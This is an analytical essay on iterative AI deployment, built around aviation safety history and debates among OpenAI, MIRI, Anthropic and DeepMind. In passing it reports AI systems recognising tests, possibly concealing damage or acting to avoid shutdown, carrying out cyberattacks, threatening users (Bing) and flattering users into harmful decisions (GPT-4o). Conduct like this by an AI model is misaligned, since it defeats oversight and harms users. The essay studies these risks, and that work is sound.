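# Is the development of advanced AI like building a plane while flying it? Arguments about iterative deployment and the loss of chances to correct course

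## What does the comparison with a plane built in flight claim, and how did aviation itself learn?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successively more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and using lessons from each release to make the next one safer. Several of the largest developers work this way because they believe laboratory testing alone cannot show how such systems will behave or what people will do with them. Critics call this building a plane while flying it. They argue that developers can learn from a failure only if they survive it, and that some faults in very capable AI might appear only once nobody can repair them. Both sides appeal to aviation, which became safe largely because people studied its failures.

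The dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers write a training program that adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers inside the model until its output fits the data, rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on building superhuman AI. In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, he told Rutt that engineers understand the program that adjusts the numbers but not why the resulting model talks. When it misbehaves, they cannot look up a faulty line of code. Rutt objected that researchers have begun to find recognisable features inside these networks. Soares agreed that there has been some progress but said that the models are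 growing faster than people's understanding of them.

A developer deploys a system when it lets the public, selected customers or its own staff put the system to real use. Use by staff before or without a public release is called internal deployment. In the comparison, a model that writes code and runs experiments inside the company that made it is already flying, even if no outsider has heard of it.

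Before an AI system is deployed, testers measure what it can do and watch how it behaves. This pre-deployment evaluation is the nearest thing AI has to an aircraft's test programme, but an AI system, unlike a wing, can sometimes tell that it is being tested. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time. Good behaviour from a system that recognises a test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

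Testers would most like to establish alignment, meaning how closely a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Soares fears an AI like a genie that understands a wish perfectly well but does something else, because its makers never managed to give it the aim they had in mind. He told Rutt that he would love to have the problem people often picture instead, in which the genie's owner words the wish badly.

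The stakes rise with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the leading companies' stated goal is AI general enough to do anything a human can do, and several say openly that they mean to go further. Some definitions of superintelligence assume that humans could not control it. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, for example, defines it as an AI too clever for its creators to understand or control. The definition used here is based only on ability and leaves that question open.

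### Who is aboard, and what is missing

In the comparison, the builders are the staff of a handful of companies and the passengers are everyone alive. Unlike air travellers, who choose to fly, people who have never used a chatbot would still share the consequences of a catastrophic AI failure. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives" (reprinted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

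The unfinished part of the plane is the knowledge of how to align a system more capable than its makers, and how to check that they have succeeded. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is aiming for AI far smarter than all humans, "and we don't know how to do that safely." Developers would dispute his pessimism about the outcome, but they disagree with him less about the current state of knowledge, since the case for learning from releases assumes that much remains to be learned.

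Nobody can step off the plane, because AI's effects would reach even people who never use it. Its developers also have a reason to keep flying. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* observes that a company that delays a model for six months of safety tests could lose its lead if its rivals carry on. Countries risk falling behind other countries in the same way. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to do it alone.

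The comparison is misleading because a plane falls if it stops in mid-air, but existing AI systems would keep working if development stopped. Rodriguez points out that companies could give up building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could go on using today's systems exactly as before. The comparison therefore doesn't show that it is too late to stop, since that conclusion relies on a fact about planes that isn't true of AI. Rivalry drives the development of more powerful systems, and most of the danger that critics have in mind comes from that development.

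The comparison is vaguest about the landing. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes an end state the company says it wants, in which people keep control and limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability loosen only as confidence in the safeguards grows. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose that control. This resembles a series of clearances to climb more than a landing, and such a flight has no obvious end. Soares, who would stop the climb, told Greenberg (2025) in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* that he favours a global ban on research and development towards superintelligence, with present chatbots left running. Meanwhile, he would work on raising human intelligence so that cleverer people might find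 a way forward. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the fear of an AI takeover overblown. He told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate what people read and hear.

### The versions in circulation

Managers spoke of building the plane while flying it long before anyone applied the phrase to AI. They meant designing a product or procedure while customers already depended on it. Around 2000, the computer-services company Electronic Data Systems based a television advertisement on the phrase, showing cheerful workers riveting an airliner together around its seated passengers. People use the idiom to complain about their workload or to boast. In these cases, the worst result is an outage or a refund, and somebody fixes the fault the next week. It is not known who first applied the phrase to AI.

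In a grimmer version, also of uncertain authorship, the plane takes off without landing gear and the crew promises to build some before the fuel runs out. Landing gear is a good choice of part because a plane doesn't need it in cruise, so the passengers could fly smoothly for hours and learn nothing about the danger. Landing is also where the strain is greatest. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bigfoot* reports that an airliner's main wheels go from rest to 140 miles an hour in less than a tenth of a second, and that parts of the tyre tread reach 500 degrees Fahrenheit. It credits careful design and testing with making the gear hold. A crew that built its gear in flight could not test it under load before having to land on it.

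People who use this version claim that AI has something like a landing, a stage different in kind from everything before it, and that a smooth flight is no evidence of how the landing will go. Soares used a related image in his conversation with Rutt. Five people walk towards a cliff on a foggy night, roped together so that if one falls, the other four fall too. They don't know how far away the cliff is. Every step brings money and military advantage. Some of them say that they will spend the money on building wings and have a decent chance of finishing them before they reach the edge.

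The best-known version of the comparison is about boarding a plane that may crash, not building one in flight. It appeared in a *New York Times* guest essay on 24 March 2023 by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the non-profit Center for Humane Technology. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an aircraft when half the engineers who built it put the chance of a fatal crash at 10%. They took the figures from a survey of more than 700 AI researchers and wrote that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane. They recommended moving "at whatever speed enables us to get this right," as Fortune (2023) reported the same day. When Raskin described the scenario to the television presenter Lester Holt, Holt replied "Leave me at the gate!", according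 to *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*.

The plane in the essay may be complete. The essay is about how much risk a passenger should accept, which is separate from whether the builders can learn in the air. The question of risk also depends entirely on the 10% figure, and the survey behind that figure is weaker than the essay suggests.

In 2022 AI Impacts, a small research group, wrote to some 4,300 people who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, about 17%, answered. Most had not built the systems that the leading companies sell, so "the engineers who built it" overstates their role. Their answers also depended on the wording of the question. The median probability was 5% for future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 10% for the same outcome arising from human inability to control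 AI, although the second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more likely. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, the medians were again 5% or 10% depending on the phrasing. Scher's statement to TVW in November 2026 that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance" of everyone dying therefore matches the median for one wording and is twice the median for another.

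The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa went further in a thread against the essay. He argued that flight safety rests on well-understood physics and data, while the AI estimates are made-up numbers. He added that AI experts gain from the impression that AI is powerful, whereas airlines gain nothing by telling passengers that flying is risky. The first objection is sound, because people who can build a technology cannot necessarily forecast it. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. But the objection weakens the comparison less than Giansiracusa supposed, because an aircraft whose engineers could not estimate the chance of a crash would not get permission to carry passengers either. His point about self-interest fits some executives better than it fits Coxon, who reportedly gave up unvested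 shares when he left.

Since 2023, some estimates have come from people closer to building the systems, but they are no more scientific. Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, who works on the safety of Anthropic's models, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of the field, said in an interview that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times). On 30 November, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026) used the boarding question again as a headline, *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, with Hinton's figures in place of the survey's.

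The comparison also leaves out the reason people fly, and it assumes that staying on the ground is safe. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a sceptical essay in Persuasion, argues that AI that could help someone design a deadly virus could also help others develop a vaccine quickly, and that holding it back might deprive people of tools against pandemics, famine or asteroids. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the benefit requires systems more capable than today's. Rodriguez thinks the models already in use could transform science and medicine by themselves. If she is right, people would lose less by waiting than the essay suggests.

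### Wings before theory

Defenders of learning by doing also appeal to aviation history. People built and flew aircraft long before anyone could compute the flow of air around them, and programs that could do so arrived only in the second half of the twentieth century. If the authorities of 1903 had demanded a full theory of flight first, the defenders argue, there would have been no aircraft and probably no theory. They reason likewise that nobody can work out from theory alone how large AI systems fail, so the only course is to build them, limit the damage and watch.

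The Wright brothers' history fits this view awkwardly. They flew kites and gliders for three years before they fitted an engine. When their 1901 glider disappointed them, they built a small wind tunnel and tested about two hundred model wings. In 1902 they made hundreds of glides, mostly low and over sand, until they could steer. Other inventors had installed engines first and crashed. Some writers on AI safety conclude that the Wrights solved control before they added power, and that AI developers should do the same. A commenter quoted in *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies* calls that reading "very revisionist".

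The commenter has a point, since the Wright brothers worked by trial and error and learned from repeated crashes. In September 1908 a propeller failed on a Wright machine at Fort Myer in Virginia, and Thomas Selfridge, flying as Orville's passenger, became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane. But the brothers took care to keep their trials small. A kite costs little, a glider that crashes from three metres above a dune breaks a wing, and neither puts a city at risk. Their history supports learning from experiment, provided the experiments can be made small.

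### How airliners became safe

Aviation's first safeguard is that an aircraft type needs a certificate before it carries paying passengers. The United States began certifying types in 1927. Under present American rules, an airliner's structure must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The maker must also show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. Test pilots fly the prototypes first. Regulators wrote many of the rules in response to earlier accidents.

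Testing an aircraft before it carries passengers does not catch every flaw. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, had passed its tests when it began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC in May 1952. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC grounded its Comets. Engineers did not know the cause, so they made dozens of modifications to address every cause they could think of, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, a second Comet fell into the sea off southern Italy with 21 people aboard, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

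This time the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough put an entire Comet in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split open from the corner of an opening in its skin. The cause was metal fatigue, in which a crack grows a little each time the cabin is pressurized. Meanwhile the Royal Navy was raising the Elba wreck from the seabed, and the recovered pieces also showed fatigue. The two lost aircraft had made roughly 1,300 and 900 flights.

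De Havilland had tested for this fault, and its test section had survived more than ten times as many pressure cycles as either aircraft flew. But the engineers had first loaded that section to well above its working pressure. This stretched the metal at the corners where cracks would otherwise begin, making it more resistant to cracking than the metal on the aircraft in service. Nobody had thought this difference important, so the test gave a misleading result. The court of inquiry under Lord Cohen heard its evidence in public in the autumn of 1954, and rival manufacturers could use it as freely as de Havilland could. A redesigned Comet was crossing the Atlantic by 1958.

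Investigators had learned almost nothing from the wrecks about the last minutes on board. David Warren, an Australian chemist who had taken part in the Comet investigation, proposed a device to record cockpit voices and instrument readings. Pilots disliked the idea and the authorities were slow to adopt it. An unexplained crash in Queensland in 1960 then led Australia to make cockpit recorders compulsory.

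Investigators needed independence as well as recordings. Under international rules dating from 1951, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the regulator since 1975 so that it can find fault with the regulator too.

Learning from near misses does less harm than learning from accidents, but aviation was late to do it systematically. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people, after the crew misread an ambiguous clearance and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning those at other airlines. In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential reports of such near misses,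 and the regulator agreed to waive penalties for most people who reported promptly. NASA was chosen to collect the reports because pilots would not admit mistakes to the regulator, which could take away their licences.

Collecting warnings is easier than acting on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that records available before the crash showed more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 on which helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near Reagan National Airport.

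Regulators were slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had given this version of an old design new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and had not told pilots about it. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Analysts at the American regulator then estimated that, without a fix, the fault might cause about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The regulator issued a warning but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way with 157 people on board. China grounded the type the next day and other countries followed. The United States was among the last to do so, and kept it grounded for twenty months.

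Despite these lapses, flying has become very safe. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one for every 5.8 million flights, and 1.13 accidents of any kind per million flights. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), put a passenger's risk of death at one in 350,000 boardings in the decade from 1968 and one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. A 10% chance of a crash is about 580,000 times the fatal accident rate of 2024, but the airline rate is a count over tens of millions of flights, while the researchers' figure is a guess about an event that has never happened and could happen only once.

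### Five conditions for learning from failure

Each of those episodes depended on something aviation could take for granted or had worked to obtain. Together they give five conditions under which an industry can become safe by learning from what goes wrong.

1. The failure is survivable for the whole. Fifty-six people died in the two Comets of 1954, and the engineers, the regulators and every other passenger remained to draw the lesson. An AI failure that disabled the people who would have to respond to it would leave nobody to do so.
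2. Somebody notices the failure. A crash is hard to miss, but a near miss needs a reporting system and a reader. An AI system might do damage that looks like ordinary error, or might conceal what it has done.
3. Investigators can find the cause. BOAC's guesses in early 1954 cost a second aircraft, and the water tank gave an answer. Engineers who cannot say why a model talks will often struggle to say why it misbehaved.
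4. Somebody can ground the fleet. This takes legal authority, the will to use it and a physical means of stopping. Copies of a model on other people's computers, or a model that acts to avoid shutdown, would weaken the means; competition weakens the will.
5. The next model resembles the last. Fatigue acts on every pressurised cabin, so a lesson from the Comet carried over to later jets. If a modest gain in an AI system's ability produces a new kind of behaviour, lessons from its predecessor may not apply. Soares gave Greenberg the example of chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are much alike and only one of whom has walked on the Moon.

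All five conditions must hold, because people learn little from a failure they survive and notice if they cannot find its cause. Someone who is 90% sure of each condition, and treats them as independent, should be only 59% sure that all of them hold. Some conditions matter more than others, however. When investigators miss a cause or a regulator hesitates, another accident follows and learning then resumes, as it did in 1954 and in 2019. When the whole does not survive a failure, learning ends. Soares's argument rests almost entirely on this last case. He told Greenberg that even a single worldwide project, without competition, would end in disaster, since first theories are always somewhat wrong and with superintelligence "you don't get retries."

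One could accept that and still doubt what it proves. A commenter on *The rocket alignment problem part 2*, a post that compares alignment with spaceflight, argues that having to succeed the first time might add 10% to the cost of a rocket. The requirement is a reason for despair, the commenter says, only if alignment is so much harder than ordinary engineering that it adds 1,000%. Space engineers do get some one-shot missions right, after long practice on parts they can test on the ground. The claim that nobody gets a second attempt therefore depends on another claim, that experiments on weaker systems will not prepare anyone for stronger ones, which is the fifth condition again.

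The strength of the comparison with a plane built in flight depends on whether these five conditions hold for AI. If all five hold, "building while flying" describes how airliners became safe, and AI developers may cite that precedent. If survivability fails, meeting the other four conditions cannot make up for it. Whether the conditions hold may also differ from one system to the next. Hindustan Times reported that AI systems from several laboratories have carried out cyberattacks on outside companies. Their developers survived and could investigate, so AI systems have so far met the survivability condition. Critics expect that to change at some level of capability, but neither they nor the developers can say in advance what that level is.

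## Why do developers say that safety requires deployment?

Developers who release AI in steps argue that the best way to learn how to make far more capable systems safe is to deploy current ones while mistakes are still small enough to fix. OpenAI has made this argument repeatedly since 2019, and its documents show how the argument developed and which limits the company accepts.

### The feedback argument

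Nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose system. When OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside programmers in June 2020, its staff had prepared mainly for influence operations, or organised campaigns to sway opinion with misleading text. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), they later stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

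OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because past influence campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles. In a pilot study, the caps made little difference to how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, could be the greater danger.

Tests before release cannot close this gap, because testers check only for problems they have thought of. OpenAI found that existing academic test sets often had little to do with the misuse it was seeing. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations. Others used multiple-choice questions, although real users mostly ask a model to write something. A year later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) made the general point that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." The company had just spent more than six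 months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it, so it was not proposing release as a substitute for testing.

Developers also argue that if they build the next model by similar methods and many of the same people use it, the present model's failures are the best available evidence about what will go wrong. Some safeguards carry over too. For example, OpenAI built programs to detect text that broke its rules, and later used them to remove such text from the training data for new models.

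If these steps are right, a company that withholds its present system only postpones the risk, because its first real users will get a more capable system whose safeguards nobody has tried outside the laboratory. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said it deployed less powerful versions to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that is generally smarter than humans. The company also wanted to give society time to adjust, which is a separate argument for gradual release.

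The GPT-3 record supports the claims about foresight and testing well, even though OpenAI wrote it. But the conclusion that safety requires deployment compares only early release with late release, so it assumes that somebody will eventually release the more capable system. People who want nobody to build that system, as MIRI does, can accept every lesson from GPT-3 and still reject the conclusion. OpenAI said in 2023 that stopping the development of AGI forever is neither possible nor desirable, but that doesn't address a proposal to stop until people know how to align it.

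The spammers and propagandists in these examples are misusing a tool that does roughly what they ask. Critics such as Soares worry more about a system whose own aims are wrong, and experience with spammers is poor preparation for that. The feedback argument could still apply to wrong aims, but only if these faults show up in weaker systems and developers recognise them.

### Staged release and iterative deployment

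OpenAI first tried releasing a model in steps with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. The model was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including fake news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller one, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

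OpenAI released the model to the public in four sizes over nine months. By its later count, the February version had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the May version 355 million, the August version 774 million and the November version 1.5 billion. From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with selected partners in AI and security. In August it said that the partners' findings, or malicious use of the version it had just published, could still change its plan for the full model.

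Some of the partners' findings supported caution. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by GPT-2, after a person had removed the weaker samples. In one group, 72% judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model produce propaganda for any of four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would probably need at least 99.9%.

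OpenAI released the full model anyway. Cornell's respondents rated the three largest versions 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on a ten-point credibility scale, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding the model was also achieving less, since more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger language models by November. OpenAI kept to its timetable partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It is therefore hard to say which finding, short of actual widespread abuse, would have stopped it.

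Staged release means giving one system to widening groups of users, with checks between the stages. With GPT-2, for example, OpenAI let partners study the full model for months before releasing it to the public, although it also used smaller versions as earlier stages. Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A company can combine the two. OpenAI first gave GPT-3 to a small group of users and dropped the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could catch misuse.

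A staged release fails if the developer loses control over who has the system. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Iterative deployment can fail even when the developer keeps that control, because the next system may differ too much from the last for the old lessons to apply.

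Control over copies also matters to the feedback argument, since what a developer learns is of little use if it can no longer act on it. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let customers reach it through an API, an interface that connects their programs to the model. In a submission to the American government, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If those hackers had been running copies on their own machines, OpenAI could not have cut them off. The argument for learning from release is therefore much weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download.

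### A continuous world and its limits

The early documents treat lessons from one model as useful for the next but say little about why. OpenAI gave a reason in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two ways AGI might arrive. In a discontinuous world, systems go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, and developers can only prepare by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make each system safe by learning from the one before.

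OpenAI said that it had moved from the first view to the second, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The feedback argument therefore depends explicitly on continuous progress, meaning that capability grows in steps small enough for each system to resemble its predecessor. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, was not persuaded that OpenAI's steps would stay that small. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time.

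The word "continuous" can also suggest a slower pace than OpenAI expects. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives only its author's views, notes that forecasters usually call progress continuous if it follows the trend of past data. Such a trend can still be very steep. OpenAI wrote that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and that the transformation should begin within a few years. People might see such changes coming but have no time to learn from one before the next arrives.

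OpenAI itself warned in the 2025 document against assuming that current training methods will produce aligned systems by default. It called lessons from earlier models or different methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It hopes more intelligent AI can help align superintelligence, but conceded that nobody has yet proved this.

OpenAI also foresaw models whose risks would be unacceptable even given their benefits. It would probably test these in secure settings, and might then restrict them to trusted users or constrained environments, or release things the AI had developed but not the AI itself. In 2023 it had also promised to change its plans significantly if the harms of continuous deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Neither text gives a measurable threshold for that point. OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework came closer to giving one. As the company described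 it in 2024, it would not deploy a model it rated "High" or "Critical" for risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium".

These concessions put OpenAI closer to its critics than its slogan about deployment suggests, since both accept that beyond some level of capability, wide release is no longer a sensible way to learn. The case for release, however, began with the public's inventiveness, which a few hundred vetted users in a secure setting will not reproduce. As models become more dangerous, developers will get less of the feedback on which the argument relies.

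### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of an old way of thinking, in which AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected within days and accused it of rewriting history. He had helped write OpenAI's definition of staged release in May 2019 and was the first author of its 2022 lessons from GPT-3. He wrote that the release of GPT-2 was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said that none of OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 had rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

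The documents from 2019 mostly support his account. OpenAI justified its caution by the risk that people would misuse convincing text, which does not depend on how AGI arrives, and it planned to study each model size before publishing the next. Opinion at the time was divided. The AI magazine The Gradient published both an open letter asking for the full model and an essay titled *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*.

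In remarks that TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage granted that releasing GPT-2 immediately would probably have done no harm, but argued that this did not make it responsible given the information available in February 2019. The distinction is fair. The feared harm did not follow GPT-2's release, but that doesn't show that it was unreasonable to check, and nobody can tell how much the checking helped prevent harm. If developers treat every such outcome as proof of excessive caution, they will be less careful each time until a fear does come true.

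His larger worry was that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and people "need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them." The feedback argument can easily lead to that standard. If real use is the best source of evidence, then a warning made before release will always look poorly supported compared with the evidence that release would provide. That does little damage when the worst result is spam, but if people could not repair the failure, it would mean waiting for proof until it was too late to act.

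MIRI's essay argues that a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction bears the entire burden of demonstrating that it will not. This demand would have been absurd for GPT-2, since nobody thought that model could kill everyone. A sensible burden would grow with the worst plausible outcome, and OpenAI seemed to accept this in 2023 when it promised increasing caution as its systems came closer to AGI. Brundage complained that the tone of the 2025 document suggested the opposite.

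OpenAI did not respond when Nolan asked for comment, but it does seem to have changed its wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version in which the caution over GPT-2 was "disproportionate" to the model's apparent power and OpenAI "didn't release the model". The page now calls the caution "outsized" and says that OpenAI "initially didn't release" GPT-2. Adding "initially" corrects the earlier wording, because OpenAI did eventually publish the model. The page still presents the episode as a product of the discontinuous view, which was the part Brundage disputed most.

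### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its argument more on what researchers need than on how users behave. Its *Core views on AI safety* explains why the company expects rapid progress and how that shapes its research. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic quotes Anthropic's reason for building frontier models. Anthropic wrote that many of its most serious safety concerns "might only arise with near-human-level systems", and that researchers can hardly make progress on them without such systems to study.

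Anthropic added that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. Small models criticise and debate too poorly to show whether either method works. In 2023, OpenAI similarly said that its best safety work had come from its most capable models because they follow instructions better and are easier to steer.

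This claim supports building strong models, but not necessarily releasing them. A laboratory could train such a model and study it privately without ever selling it. The connection between research and release is mostly financial. In 2024 OpenAI put the cost of creating a highly capable model at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which a private company has to recover but a publicly funded laboratory might not. The claim also gives every safety-minded company a reason to keep its models among the most advanced. *The Checklist*, a plan from inside Anthropic, lists running short of computing power and missing a major technical advance as threats to the company's safety work.

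Google DeepMind has stated the assumption behind step-by-step learning more precisely than either rival. Its *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not jump sharply relative to the computing power, data and research effort invested. If so, developers can test their safety methods as capability grows and catch assumptions that fail only at higher levels, and they don't need methods that would work on AI of unlimited ability. DeepMind cites evidence that ordinary scaling has tended not to produce sudden large jumps on sufficiently broad tests.

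DeepMind cautioned that developers still need foresight, and wider safety margins when improvements are harder to predict. Its definition of continuity also measures progress against inputs, such as research effort, rather than time. If AI systems took over much of the research, effort could multiply within months, and capability could rise sharply in that time without violating the assumption. However, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a release's social and technical effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Successive systems could therefore be similar enough for lessons from one to apply to the next, but arrive too quickly for anyone to learn those lessons in time.

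### The interest of those who make the argument

Developers earn money from the releases they defend on grounds of safety. When OpenAI launched its API in 2020, it said openly that it had chosen that form of release partly because sales would help pay for its research, including safety research, and partly because it could respond more easily to misuse. In 2022 it reported that customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 adjusted to follow users' intentions, which had begun as alignment research. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* says that learning from deployment suits the company's commercial strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the case for iterative deployment is primarily a business one. In his view, safety also favors it for now, but essentially by coincidence.

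The commercial interest does not refute the argument, because who profits does not determine whether users surprise developers or whether those surprises help with the next model. But it does affect how much trust the evidence deserves. OpenAI chose which lessons from GPT-3 to publish, and in 2022 it was still looking for ways to share statistics on safety incidents. The interest also matters for predicting what a company will do. When safety and revenue both favour release, a release is weak evidence of which one motivated the company. OpenAI acknowledged in the same document that safety and revenue would sometimes diverge, since more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate and each delay costs sales.

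*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral third party choosing who gets early access to the model. Auditors the developer selects may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A neutral third party would remove that fear and make it harder for the developer to choose only friendly testers.

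## What have real use and testing revealed so far?

If the feedback argument is right, real use should expose faults that tests missed, someone should notice them in time, and the developer should be able to fix them. Cases since 2020 bear on all three claims. In the early cases, public products misbehaved in front of users. By 2026, the most serious failures were happening inside the companies, several of them during tests meant to make release safer.

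### Faults that users found

People misused GPT-3 in many more ways than the propaganda OpenAI had prepared for. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with misuse it had no clear policy for. It had also first seen GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product. It published these lessons 21 months after opening access to the model. It reported hundreds of abusers, but that count includes only those it caught, and it did not say how long any particular abuse had gone on.

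Microsoft's Bing chatbot failed faster and more publicly. On 7 February 2023, after limited trials in India and elsewhere, Microsoft began admitting people from a waiting list to a conversational version of its search engine, based on an early form of GPT-4. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, or insisted that the year was 2022. On 14 February it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said the next day that sessions of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. On 17 February it limited users to five questions a session, a cap it later relaxed in stages. The cap kept users out of the long conversations in which the fault appeared, but did not fix the fault itself.

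On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. The new version flattered users, praising foolish business plans and encouraging harmful decisions. Tests before release had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and relied on the favourable test and trial results. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In early May, OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the existing checks on flattery. It then added tests for flattery and said it would treat such faults as grounds for blocking a release.

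Users exposed both faults quickly and the companies responded within days, much as the feedback argument predicts. But people had seen signs of both before release. Someone had complained on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude and belligerent, and OpenAI's expert testers had said they were uneasy about GPT-4o. Laboratory testing could reveal these faults, but the people who controlled the releases didn't give the warnings enough weight.

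The GPT-4o case also shows a weakness in relying on user feedback for safety, because users' approval had helped to cause the fault. A thumbs-up means that a user liked an answer, but the answer may still have been bad for them. This update's flattery was so crude that people mocked it online, but users might have kept approving of a milder version.

### The long-running model

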